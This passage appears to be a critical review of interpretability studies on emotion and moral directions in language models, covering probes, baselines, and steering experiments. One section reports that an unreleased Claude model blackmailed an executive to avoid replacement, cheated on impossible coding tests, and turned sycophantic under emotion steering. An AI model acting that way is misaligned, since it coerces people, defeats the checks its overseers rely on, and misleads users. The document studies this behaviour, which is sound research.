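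Keeman also used a lexicon that links about 14,000 English words to emotions. The emotional texts contained slightly fewer of these words than the neutral ones (6.0 per cent compared with 7.1), and the lexicon did little to distinguish the eight emotions from one another. This is some evidence that simple word associations aren't enough to name the emotion, though a language model's word vectors contain far richer associations than a hand-built lexicon.

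The neural classifier named the intended emotion in only 5.2 per cent of the emotional texts, compared with 82.5 per cent of texts with emotion words. Keeman sees the same split here between detecting an emotion and naming it. But random guessing would give 14.3 per cent, so the classifier's errors were systematic, and most came from labelling texts as disgust. Its seven categories also can't match the eight emotions one to one. Its failure is weak evidence about what a large language model encodes, particularly since Keeman's own probes identified specific emotions so well in texts of the same kind.

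An obvious next step is to train a word-count classifier on five of the topics and test it on the sixth. The texts are public, and the experiment would take minutes on a laptop. If the classifier were nearly as accurate as the probes, vocabulary could explain most of the evidence for detection without emotion words. If its accuracy were near chance, the case that the probes detect more than vocabulary would be much stronger.

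No independent team appears to have repeated Keeman's experiments. Keido Labs, the research group behind them, lists an ongoing follow-up, which it says found that detection and naming lie along perpendicular directions. That wouldn't establish two mechanisms, because the directions could also be perpendicular on the single map. The group also plans to release a version of Gemma with its emotion-detection pathway suppressed. If that model could still name emotions but could no longer tell emotional texts from neutral ones, and equally large changes elsewhere had no such effect, this would show that the two abilities are separable in a way no published experiment has.

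## What do emotion representations contain, and do they change what the model does?

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, an early study of emotion inside language models, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. One of the network's units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Holding that unit at a high value made the network write praise, and holding it at a low value made it write complaints.

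Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction instead of a unit. Sofroniew and colleagues credit them with showing that the direction exists, that it can influence the output, and that negation affects it. Tigges and colleagues also found that models collect information about sentiment at punctuation marks such as commas. A comma has no emotional associations, so the sentiment in its hidden state must come from earlier words, though the model might just be adding up those words' associations.

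### Building vectors from stories

Sofroniew and colleagues looked beyond whether an emotion is positive or negative and studied 171 emotion words, from "blissful" to "vindictive". For each word and each of 100 topics, such as a car towed from its owner's driveway, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, about 205,000 stories in total. They told Claude never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym, and to convey the feeling through means such as actions, dialogue and physical sensations.

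They then ran the stories through the same model and recorded its hidden states, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way up. In each story, they averaged over the tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is

*v* = average *h* over that emotion's stories − average *h* over all emotions' stories

The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so the subtraction cancels most of what the topics and the storytelling contribute. To remove other irrelevant variation, the researchers found the axes along which hidden states varied most on emotionally neutral text, and projected out enough of them to account for half the variance. Their main findings also held without this step.

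Converting a vector into scores for possible next tokens gives a rough idea of its content. The "sad" vector raises the scores of "grief", "tears" and "lonely". The "desperate" vector raises the scores of "urgent", "bankrupt" and "desperate" itself, although the prompt had banned that word from the stories. We would expect this whether the vector represented desperation in general or the vocabulary that usually surrounds the word, such as "debts", "lawyers" and "pawn shops".

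Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well a story's vocabulary alone identifies its emotion. Anthropic has not released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another researcher had generated with the same prompt and a different model. Barenholtz represented each story as the plain average of its words' vectors from GloVe, word2vec or fastText, without using a language model. On topics held out from training, these averages were enough to distinguish each emotion from the other 11 with a mean AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Using them to choose one emotion out of 12 gave the right answer 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for guessing.

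Even a direction made only from the vector for the emotion's name, with no stories, reached 0.75 to 0.80. So banning the name removes little of the information that words provide.

This doesn't show that Claude relies on word associations, because Barenholtz had no scores for Claude on the same stories. A more direct comparison is possible with *The Pain Axis*, in which Tagliabue and colleagues (2026) found a direction in 25 language models that separates descriptions of painful situations from other sentences, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00. Barenholtz's word averages reached 0.85 to 0.88 on the same sentences. They reached only 0.66 to 0.71 at telling pain from intense positive experiences, whereas Tagliabue and colleagues report that all 25 models separated the two. Word averages apparently confuse pain with intensity in general more than the language models do.

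Because Claude wrote the stories, the vectors might also capture its writing habits. To check, Sofroniew and colleagues ran the vectors over a large collection of documents from other sources. The passages that activated each vector most strongly illustrated the right emotion, which suggests that the vectors aren't limited to Claude's style. But these passages don't show how often a vector misses an emotion that a human writer expresses less conventionally.

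### Changing only a number

The painkiller template from Sofroniew and colleagues avoids most problems of vocabulary because only the dose of Tylenol changes. They measured the emotion vectors at the colon just before the model's reply. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active.

Grammar and topic stay the same at every dose, so neither can explain the change, though large numbers might be alarming in themselves. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors cannot test such cases.

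A second version of the template counts against that. The user says they feel great and their pain is gone after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, and asks for help getting more. At the digit that differs, Sofroniew and colleagues found no clear difference in the "terrified" vector's activity in the early layers. The vector became more active for the larger dose only in later layers, and the gap was widest just before the reply. If "8" were just a more alarming token than "1", the activity should already have differed in the early layers. The model may have learned from overdose warnings that "8000 mg" and "Tylenol" are a bad combination, but responding to the combination still takes more than adding up the effects of separate words.

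Another experiment tested whether the model represents which person feels which emotion. In 16 scenarios, two people had different emotions, and a later statement referred back to both people. At a word like "her" that referred to one of them, the vector for that person's emotion became more active in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. Both emotion words were already in the text, so their combined associations would not favor the right one. This is some of the best evidence that the model represents more than the overall mood of a passage, although the scenarios named the emotions outright.

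Sofroniew and colleagues' results show that the emotion vectors can respond to a change in meaning while the grammar stays the same. They didn't run the reverse of the Tylenol test, which would keep the dose fixed and vary the sentence structure, so their results don't show whether the vectors also respond to a change in grammar alone.

### Whose emotion is it?

If the "afraid" vector is active just before Claude replies, it could represent the user's fear, the danger of the situation, or the tone of the coming reply. To distinguish these possibilities, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's mood should differ from the tone of a sensible reply. In one, a user cheerfully plans to save on a hotel by driving all night after more than 24 hours without sleep.

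Activity at the end of the user's message was almost unrelated to activity just before the reply (*r* = 0.11). The "loving" vector rose between the two points in every case. Activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional content better (*r* = 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (*r* = 0.59). Eight prompts is a small sample, but the results suggest that the vectors represent whichever emotion matters for the next few words. Part of the fear in the Tylenol test may therefore be the concern that Claude is about to express. That concern can't explain all of the fear, because the "terrified" vector had already risen during the user's message.

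The researchers also looked for separate representations of the two speakers in a dialogue. They had a model write dialogues in which a person and an AI assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion, then computed vectors for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns. The vectors fell into two sets, one for the emotions of whoever is speaking and one for those of the other party. The two sets were nearly perpendicular, but the emotions were arranged in much the same way within each.

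The emotion vectors were similar whether the speaker was the human or the assistant, and also when the two were renamed "Person 1" and "Person 2". So the researchers found no special set of vectors for Claude's own emotions. They think the model mostly inherits its emotion vectors from pretraining, where it learns to predict all kinds of characters. Further training changes how active these vectors are. In Sonnet 4.5, it made "gloomy" and "brooding" more active and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. The researchers used the same vectors for the model before and after this training, so the comparison doesn't test whether the vectors themselves changed.

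Sofroniew and colleagues looked for emotional states that last in a language model, much as a person who gets bad news usually stays sad while reading something else. They trained a probe on dialogues in which a character's emotion was sometimes hidden or irrelevant to the conversation. On held-out dialogues, the probe picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7 per cent by chance.

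But on ordinary documents the probe responded weakly, and mostly to passages with no obvious emotion, so the researchers suspect it had learned quirks of its training data. They found no persistent emotional state. The model might still store one in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or retrieve the emotion from earlier tokens whenever it becomes relevant.

### How the emotions are arranged

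The two main axes of variation among Claude's 171 emotion vectors resemble dimensions psychologists use to describe emotions, pleasantness and arousal (how agitated or calm an emotion is). The first axis runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. It accounts for 26 per cent of the variation and correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant 45 of the emotions are. The second accounts for 15 per cent and correlates at 0.66 with arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, and they expect simple word vectors to have a similar layout. The layout is therefore a useful check that the vectors are sensible, but it doesn't show that the model uses them.

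Choi and Weber found that emotion representations in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B form a V, with neutral text at the point, positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other. They measured the distance between two emotions by how easily a classifier could separate Reddit comments expressing them. The layout matched human ratings better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. The V shape means that pleasantness and arousal are not independent, since strongly positive and strongly negative emotions both tend to be intense. Straight lines still approximated the layout well.

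However, Choi and Weber asked the models to name the emotion in each comment and used only the comments the models labelled correctly, about 19 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Mistral. The hidden states for those comments may partly reflect the answer the model was about to give, which would make the emotions look better separated than they are when a model processes text without being asked to name an emotion.

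Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, also found that pleasantness was the main axis in Llama 3.1 8B. They interpreted the second axis as a sense of control, the third as approach or avoidance, and only the fourth as arousal. They based these labels on which emotions fall at each end of an axis, so the labels are loose. Pleasantness is the part of the layout that the studies agree on.

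Reichman and colleagues also measured how well individual neurons separate one emotion from the rest. For six basic emotions, an average of 75 per cent of the neurons in each layer did so with an AUROC above 0.9, far more than a single sentiment neuron. This figure is suspiciously high. The texts may have contained easy cues, because the emotional directions came from neutral sentences that a model had rewritten to be as emotional as possible.

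The cosine between two emotion vectors can depend heavily on what is subtracted when computing them. Sofroniew and colleagues computed Anthropic's vectors for Claude from averages and subtracted the mean over all emotions, and opposite emotions had negative cosines. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, subtracted the mean over neutral text and found no model in which opposites had a negative cosine. In the model that separated them best, the cosine between "happy" and "sad" was 0.32. Jeong takes this as a sign that small models represent emotion differently, but incorrectly describes Anthropic's vectors as features from a sparse autoencoder and used a different subtraction.

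That difference alone could change the sign of the cosine. Suppose neutral text lies at (0, 0), happy text at (3, 1) and sad text at (3, −1). Measured from neutral text, the two emotions have a cosine of 0.8, because both differ from it mainly along the first axis. Measured from their own average, (3, 0), the same two points become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1.

The pain study had the opposite problem. Tagliabue and colleagues first subtracted an average that included fearful and unhappy sentences, which pushed the pain direction away from both emotions. Its cosine with fear was 0.12 with that baseline and 0.58 with neutral text as the baseline, so much of the apparent difference between pain and fear came from the choice of baseline.

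### Other languages and images

If an emotion direction represents an emotion and not a set of English words, it should also work in other languages. Reichman and colleagues found emotion directions using rewritten sentences and compared them with directions from eight collections of human-written text in English, Spanish, German, Italian, French and Hindi. The collections ranged from tweets to eighteenth- and nineteenth-century German plays. Directions for the same emotion had average cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.94, with little difference between English and the other languages.

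Those cosines are hard to interpret without the matching figures for different emotions. Jeong found that hidden states for unrelated factual sentences had average cosines of 0.69 to 0.99 in four small models, so a high cosine may only mean that all the vectors point roughly the same way. The probe results are more informative. Probes using the directions from rewritten sentences classified the emotion in human-written text with 39 to 47 per cent accuracy, which is above chance and about as good in other languages as in English, but still wrong more than half the time.

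Images are a stricter test of the vocabulary explanation because they contain no words. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, studied models that take both images and text. They computed vectors for six basic emotions from three sets of stories and, separately, from four sets of images, including photographs of faces and generated scenes.

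Within a model, the text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31, but they had similar effects. When the researchers added a text vector to the hidden states of the image tokens while the model processed an image of a face, the matching emotion became a more likely answer and the others became less likely. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. A vector for just the word "anger" would not obviously change answers about faces this way, so the result is good evidence that text and images share part of an emotion representation.

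Xing and colleagues also tested whether adding emotion vectors affected other information. In one model, adding vectors derived from images changed the emotion the model reported for 47 per cent of face photographs, but the gender it reported for only 2 per cent. A test of grammar would need a similar measure of a property that should stay the same. However, the model may have been more confident about gender to begin with, in which case adding any vector would have changed fewer of its gender answers.

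Another of their tests is weaker than it looks. They rotated the text vectors to line up with the image vectors for five emotions, then checked whether the rotation also worked for the sixth. It did for three of the four image sets, with cosines of 0.29 to 0.53. But they had subtracted the average of all six vectors from each one, so the six add up to roughly zero, and the first five largely determine the last. They did compare their results with shuffled emotions, which reduces the problem if the shuffled vectors also add up to zero.

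The fourth image set, a collection of real faces called RAF-DB, matched the text poorly. Its vectors placed disgust closer to happiness and fear closer to anger. Across the study, changing the source of the stories or images altered the relations between emotions more than changing the model did. Researchers who use a single set of stories may therefore mistake features of their stories for features of the model.

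### Do the vectors change what Claude prefers?

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between two activities, for every ordered pair from a list of 64. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players by who beats whom. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

They then asked the model about each activity separately and measured the activation of the emotion vectors as it processed the activity's description. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the activity's Elo rating at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

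To test whether the vectors affect the choice, the researchers added an emotion vector to the descriptions of half the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised those activities' Elo scores by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity previously evenly matched with another would win about 77 per cent of the time after the first change and 15 per cent after the second. Across 35 vectors, each vector's steering effect correlated at 0.85 with the correlation the researchers had measured beforehand for that vector.

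The added vectors were large, at half the typical length of a hidden state, but disruption alone would not have raised and lowered preferences in the predicted order. The result is therefore good evidence that the model can use something in these vectors to make choices.

It is less clear that the model uses 35 separate emotions. Pleasantness is the main axis along which the emotion representations vary, and a single good-to-bad signal could produce much of the pattern. Steering might also make the model represent an activity, such as formatting a table, as more pleasant without changing how it weighs pleasant tasks against unpleasant ones.

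### Blackmail and cheating

Pleasantness doesn't explain the effects on bad behavior as easily. In one test, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues ran this test on an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5, because the released version shows too much awareness of being tested to attempt blackmail.

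In another test, Claude has to write code to add up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. The lists in the test happen to be evenly spaced, so it can cheat by checking a few numbers and applying a formula that gives wrong answers for other lists. The researchers steered with a strength of only 5 per cent of the typical length of a hidden state:

| Steering | Blackmail (per cent) | Cheating (per cent) |
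|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 30 |
| Towards "desperate" | 72 | 100 |
| Away from "desperate" | 0 | 0 |
| Towards "calm" | 0 | 0 |
| Away from "calm" | 66 | 100 |

The cheating results held more widely, across seven impossible coding tasks. The model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70 per cent of the time when steered strongly towards it. Random damage to the model would be unlikely to raise bad behavior when steering one way and lower it when steering the other.

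Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on how pleasant the emotion is. Adding a little of the anger vector increased blackmail, but adding a lot made Claude reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it with nothing to threaten to expose. The blackmail rate fell although the behavior was hardly better, and the reason wouldn't be clear from the rate alone.

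The cheating experiment is also evidence that the vectors do more than promote emotional words. The "desperate" vector promotes words like "urgent" and "bankrupt", but when the researchers steered towards it on the list task, Claude cheated in calm, methodical prose that didn't use those words or otherwise sound desperate. Steering away from "calm" produced as much cheating on that task, but with outbursts in capital letters.

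The vector comes from stories about desperate people, who often act drastically. In one, a woman who wasn't picked for a football team sends the coach a 1,200-word email with every statistic from her last two seasons. The vector may therefore include a push towards drastic action as well as the feeling that leads to it. Sofroniew and colleagues might not see this as an objection, because by "functional emotions" they mean patterns of behavior modelled on how people act under an emotion. But it means the experiment can't separate the emotional significance of a situation from the behavior that usually goes with it.

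Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector also generally made Claude more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and subtracting these vectors made it harsher. In one example, a user believed their paintings predicted the future. Claude normally pushed back politely, but with the "loving" vector added, it called the ability "a profound gift".

### When reading and steering come apart

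These studies contain several cases in which how accurately a direction can be used to detect emotion does not match how well it steers emotion in the model's output. None contains a clean example of a direction that detects emotion accurately but fails to steer it.

Reichman and colleagues could read emotions in human-written text with less than 50 per cent accuracy, but their steering was very effective. It raised the share of English texts for which Llama gave the target emotion as its answer from 9 to 83 per cent, and the share for the other languages from 8 to 84 per cent. However, they trained a small network for each emotion to shift the hidden states until the model gave the desired answer, rather than just adding a direction. The high success rate is therefore better evidence that the training worked than of what the model had represented.

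Reichman and colleagues also penalized large changes to the hidden states during training, to preserve meaning. One of their examples suggests this didn't always work. Steering towards fear turned a French sentence meaning "I knew I was taking risks" into one that begins "I fear that", which replaces knowledge with worry and uses the wrong form of the verb.

A change in an internal score doesn't show that a model's output changed, because adding a vector to a hidden state automatically raises the state's score along that vector. In Jeong's results, the "happy" score rose by 16 in the base version of Llama 3.2 3B and by 7,591 in the base version of Gemma 3 1B. The larger rise doesn't imply a proportionally larger emotional effect. Jeong attributes much of the difference to the fact that nearly all of Gemma's hidden states point the same way.

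The generated texts are better evidence. Across Jeong's models, which had between 124 million and 3 billion parameters, a separate emotion classifier detected the intended shift in 37 of 40 cases. But in the Llama model, stronger steering made the text incoherent, even though the internal emotion scores had moved in the intended direction.

In GPT-2, the smallest model, Jeong steered an aggressive text towards calm. When the steering strength doubled from 0.01 to 0.02, the classifier's probability of anger fell from 0.95 to 0.04 and its probability of joy rose from almost zero to 0.53. Since joy differs from calm, the vector may have moved the text from unpleasant to pleasant without conveying calm in particular.

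## Do models represent moral weight beyond morally loaded words?

Wrongful acts are usually unpleasant to read about, so a direction that seems to track moral weight may only track pleasantness. That was the worry about the moral direction Schramowski and colleagues found in BERT. A better test uses sentences in which the moral status of an act depends on several words together, such as the pair about lying to protect or humiliate a brother.

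### Four probes during training

Reblitz-Richardson trained four kinds of probe on 37 snapshots of OLMo-2 1B, taken every 1,000 steps from the start of training to step 36,000. Each probe had to tell apart the two halves of minimal pairs. "Onset" is the first snapshot at which a probe's accuracy, averaged over the model's 16 layers, reached 70 per cent. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Probe | Example of a contrast | Word counts alone | Onset (steps) | Accuracy at onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
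|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | betrayed / greeted the woman | 86 | 1,000 | 76 | 96 |
| Sentiment | excellent / terrible food | 80 | 2,000 | 79 | 98 |
| Compositional moral | lied to protect / to humiliate | 63 | 5,000 | 71 | 77 |
| Syntax | handed the finished / handed finished the report | 59 | 6,000 | 72 | 77 |

The onsets follow the lexical floors exactly, with the probe reaching 70 per cent earlier on pairs that word counts separate better. Their order therefore doesn't establish that the model first learns which words are morally loaded, then how words combine into a moral or immoral act, and finally what makes a sentence grammatical. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and doesn't use the order as evidence for compositional encoding.

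The 70 per cent threshold is the same for every probe, but the floors differ. At onset, the moral-word probe was ten points less accurate than word counts, which need no language model, and the sentiment probe was slightly below its floor. The compositional and syntax probes were 8 and 13 points above theirs. The early onsets therefore don't show that the model represented anything beyond vocabulary, nor is there evidence from the later ones that it was slower to combine words. A fairer comparison would use datasets with equal floors, or define onset as the point where a probe first beats its own floor.

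The order of the last two is uncertain. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the compositional experiment with four random splits of the data, and the onset came at step 4,000 for two splits and step 7,000 for the other two. Reblitz-Richardson used only one split for the syntax probe.

Both probes level off at 77 per cent. A model of this size may encode no more than that, or averaging away the word order may cause the limit. Running the compositional probe on a larger model would help show which explanation is right, but Reblitz-Richardson hasn't yet done so.

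### Lying to protect and lying to humiliate

The 200 compositional pairs keep the main action the same and change a word or two that decide its moral status. Reblitz-Richardson wrote them by hand, in four groups of 50:

| What decides the moral status | Example | Word counts (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | She lied to her parents to protect / humiliate her younger brother | 64 |
| Recipient | He gave the last loaf to the hungry / wealthy stranger | 59 |
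| Consequence | He kept the secret to keep his sister safe / hurt | 61 |
| Role | The judge accepted the gift to free the innocent / guilty prisoner | 57 |

No sentence contains any of 47 strongly loaded words, such as "murder" or "stole", and the two sentences in each pair share at least 60 per cent of their content words. The scoring slightly favors the classifier based on word counts, because Reblitz-Richardson flipped its score whenever it was wrong more often than right, so 45 per cent accuracy became 55.

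In the fully trained model, a probe trained on all four groups was 86 per cent accurate at its best layer. When it was trained on three groups and tested on the fourth, it averaged 84.8 per cent (between 80 and 91 for each group), compared with 59.8 per cent for word counts. The probe was therefore almost as accurate on kinds of sentence it had not been trained on. On the role pairs, where word counts did worst, it scored 85 per cent after training on other role pairs and 81 per cent after training only on the other three groups.

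Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model derives moral status from context, because a probe that relied on the identity of the contrast words could not have achieved these scores. The scores do rule out the possibility that the probe had only memorized those words.

But the probe may still be detecting pleasantness. In the published examples, the moral versions contain "protect", "welcome", "safe", "provide" and "innocent", and the immoral ones contain "humiliate", "unwelcome", "hurt", "deprive" and "guilty". A baseline that uses averaged word vectors could pick up that difference where word counts can't, but the study doesn't include one. Barenholtz's results with emotional stories suggest that such a baseline might do well.

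The recipient pairs are the best evidence that the probe isn't just detecting pleasant words, because in the pair about the loaf the kinder act has the less pleasant word. The probe still scored at least 80 per cent on every held-out group, including the recipient pairs. If most of these pairs resemble the one about the loaf, the probe can't be detecting pleasantness. The other published example, in which a warm coat goes to either a "shivering child" or a "bored heir", is less clear. "Hungry" might also be associated with words like "protect" and "provide", because people in need are the ones others protect and provide for. Researchers could settle whether the probe detects pleasantness by testing it only on pairs in which the moral version has the less pleasant word.

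Reblitz-Richardson describes the role pairs as having the same components on both sides, but the published examples replace one word with another, such as "innocent" with "guilty". A true role reversal would only rearrange the words, as in "The judge freed the innocent man and jailed the guilty one" and "The judge freed the guilty man and jailed the innocent one".

Another possible cue is how natural the sentences are. People rarely invite a new colleague to lunch to make her feel unwelcome, and "to keep his sister hurt today" is odd English. If the immoral version is usually the more surprising one, a probe that detected only surprise would also transfer between groups. This would be easy to check, because a language model assigns a probability to any sentence.

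Transfer accuracy was 55 per cent before training, close to chance. It passed 70 per cent by step 3,000 and levelled off at about 82 per cent around step 9,000. An untrained network of the same design therefore doesn't produce the result, which addresses the concern raised in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The comparison doesn't show whether the trained model relies on context or word associations, however, because an untrained network has learned neither.

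Reblitz-Richardson lists three standard checks but runs none of them: holding out every pair that contains a given word, testing on paraphrases, and breaking the link between the label and some surface feature. The transfer result arguably makes the first unnecessary, but it doesn't replace the third, because pleasantness could correlate with the label in all four groups. Paraphrases are also untested, so we don't know whether the probe would still work on "To keep her little brother out of trouble, she told her parents something untrue". The result comes from one small model and English sentences written by one person.

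### One moral signal or several?

A model might represent moral weight as a single quantity, or it might represent betrayal differently from cruelty. Much of the research on this relies on Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed with others. It sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. Each has a characteristic violation, such as harm for care and betrayal for loyalty. The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, cluster separately from loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind people into groups. A rival theory holds that all moral judgments are ultimately about harm.

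Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five original moral foundations in seven base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and their instruct versions. They started from one-sentence scenarios that psychologists had already tested on people. In one, a girl laughs at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to expand the set to more than 200 scenarios per category, and experts reviewed the additions. On a five-point scale of wrongness, 39 people rated the new scenarios 3.31 on average and the originals 3.45.

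The control scenarios describe violations of social norms, such as eating soup with one's fingers at a formal dinner, which break a convention without being morally wrong. Each foundation's vector is the difference of means between its scenarios and these violations, taken at the last token. The violations are a better control than neutral text because both groups of scenarios describe people doing things they shouldn't, in the same style. The five vectors also can't all represent negative words, because VADER, a program that adds up the sentiment of words, scored the loyalty scenarios as more positive on average than the social-norm ones, and the authority scenarios as more negative. But moral wrongs tend to be more serious than breaches of etiquette, so every vector could include a general measure of how bad an act is.

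Yu and colleagues tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled with moral foundations. They scored each post by how far its hidden state lay along a foundation's vector, then compared posts about that foundation with a baseline group. The paper describes this group in different places as social-norm posts, non-moral posts, or posts without the foundation's label. In all seven base models, posts about each of the five foundations scored higher than the baseline along the matching vector in at least one layer.

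The differences were small. The AUROC was highest in Qwen2.5-7B, where it averaged 0.66 across foundations. Across the base models, the median was 0.61 for authority, the easiest foundation to separate, and 0.56 for loyalty, the hardest. An AUROC of 0.56 means that a post about loyalty outscores a baseline post only 56 per cent of the time. These results come from the best layer among those where the difference had the expected sign. With dozens of layers to choose from, even a random direction would often score above 0.5 at its best layer, so the results should be compared with those of random directions put through the same search.

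Going from single-sentence scenarios to Reddit posts is a demanding test, so modest scores don't mean that the models lack moral representations. But the posts also differ in topic. Posts about authority probably mention governments and police more often, and a vector that captured only this difference would pass the test. Yu and colleagues argue that the separate directions support the theory that morality has several foundations over the theory that it is all about harm. This is weak evidence, since a model can also distinguish texts about schools from texts about hospitals. A supporter of the harm theory would also expect a model to distinguish a disloyal teammate from a disrespectful pupil.

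The base models already had these directions, so instruction training didn't create them. Its effect varied by model, strengthening the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B and weakening it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. In the base Llama-3.1-8B, foundation posts scored lower than the baseline at a third of layers, averaged over foundations, compared with 4 per cent in the instruct version. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that a three-dimensional moral subspace in OLMo-3 took shape during pretraining, with its cosine to its final pretrained form rising from 0.869 at step 1,000 to 0.999. Later training rotated the subspace once, to a cosine of 0.757, and it then stayed in place.

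### What the moral vectors are made of

Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to break the vectors into features. At every fourth layer of four models, they took the ten features closest to each foundation's vector. They found the web texts that activated each feature most strongly, had GPT-5.1 describe what those texts had in common, and asked people who knew the theory to check the descriptions.

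Some features in the instruct Llama-3.1-8B fit their moral foundation. Several care features, for example, respond to descriptions of suffering and atrocities. Others look more like features for topics or writing styles. One authority feature responds to organizational management systems and another to polite, expert-sounding answers to questions, while a fairness feature responds to the grading of evidence in scientific studies. Such texts may be loosely related to authority and fairness, but they need not involve any wrongdoing.

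The labels aren't always reliable. The paper's text lists one feature under care, as an example of emotional distress, but its table lists the same feature under authority, as management methods. The procedure found no feature for loyalty that GPT-5.1 could label with confidence, which Yu and colleagues attribute to their limited sample of 50,000 web documents.

### Steering moral answers

To test whether the vectors affect what a model does, Yu and colleagues added them to the hidden states while the models answered a questionnaire about moral values. Each answer is a number from 1 to 5. Instead of sampling an answer, the researchers took the average of the five numbers, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. They varied the strength of the push, ρ, from −0.2 to 0.2 of the typical length of a hidden state, and fitted a straight line:

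change in score = *k* × ρ

In the instruct Llama-3.1-8B, *k* was 1.42, so the strongest push raised the score for the targeted foundation by about 0.28 points. In the instruct Mistral-7B, *k* was 2.62, so the strongest push raised the score by about half a point. The base version of Mistral hardly responded, with a *k* of 0.13. Across the 14 models and five foundations, 68 of the 70 combinations had a layer where the score rose in a nearly straight line with ρ.

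That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because Yu and colleagues tried every layer and kept one where the line sloped upwards and fitted well. Adding a small vector in any direction tends to change a score roughly in proportion to the vector's size, and a random vector would raise a given score about half the time. With dozens of layers to choose from, many random vectors would probably meet the standard in at least one, so the sizes of the slopes matter more than how many qualify.

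A vector might also make a model give higher numbers to everything. For the main experiment, Yu and colleagues report how each vector changed the score for its own foundation, which can't rule this out. In a follow-up experiment, they steered with the difference between the care and authority vectors and gave the models a different questionnaire, about values in general, with scoring that removed any overall tendency towards high or low numbers. Steering towards care should strengthen values such as benevolence and weaken values such as tradition and conformity. It moved the scores in the predicted direction in 76 per cent of cases, but the results varied a lot between models. The base Qwen2.5-7B moved in the predicted direction on every measure and the base Mistral-7B on none. The theory also predicts more liberal answers to a question about political views, but only 4 of the 14 models became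 more liberal.

Steering with ten autoencoder features together had a larger effect on the targeted score than steering with the full vector in 17 of 20 comparisons. This is evidence that the features affect the answers, although some of them may represent management or expert prose rather than anything moral.

Steering with the full vectors did little harm to the models' other abilities. The 11 models tested on general knowledge lost at most 2.25 percentage points. That test is multiple choice, so it can't show whether steering would make a model's sentences ungrammatical.

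There is even less evidence about where models use moral information. In an exploratory test on OLMo-3 7B, Reblitz-Richardson found that probes detected moral content best in the middle of the network, while interventions on the hidden states had the most effect at the first layer. Reblitz-Richardson cautions that the test had no control for specificity. Intervening at the first layer is also close to replacing the word itself, because the model has barely begun to combine words there.

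### A common moral component

If a model has several moral directions, they may overlap. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the overlap by training a separate probe for each of six moral foundations and comparing the probes' weights by cosine similarity. Values near 1 would mean the model has a single moral signal, and values near 0 would mean the foundations have nothing in common.

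The cosines fell in between, averaging 0.26 in OLMo-2 1B. In a simplified picture, each direction has length 1 and is the sum of a part that all six share and a part of its own at right angles to everything else. The cosine between any two directions then equals the squared length of the shared part, so that part makes up about 26 per cent of each direction's squared length. The averages were similar in a larger OLMo model and one with a different architecture.

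For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral directions in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013. The probes for these concepts were as accurate as the moral ones, so probe failure doesn't explain the low cosine.

Each moral sentence has its own neutral twin, so a shared baseline can't explain the moral figure of 0.26. When Reblitz-Richardson instead compared six non-moral concepts with one common pool of 40 neutral sentences, the average cosine rose to 0.53. All six arrows from neutral to concept then start at the same point, so any peculiarity of the neutral sentences appears in every arrow.

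However, the component the moral directions share may not be moral. Reblitz-Richardson points out that moral sentences are also emotionally charged, and that the study didn't control for general emotional salience. Such a control might compare directions for six kinds of emotional event, each with neutral counterparts. The existing comparison is also uneven because the six moral foundations are varieties of one thing, while tense, formality and topic are unrelated to one another. Directions for six kinds of illness or sport might well share a component too.

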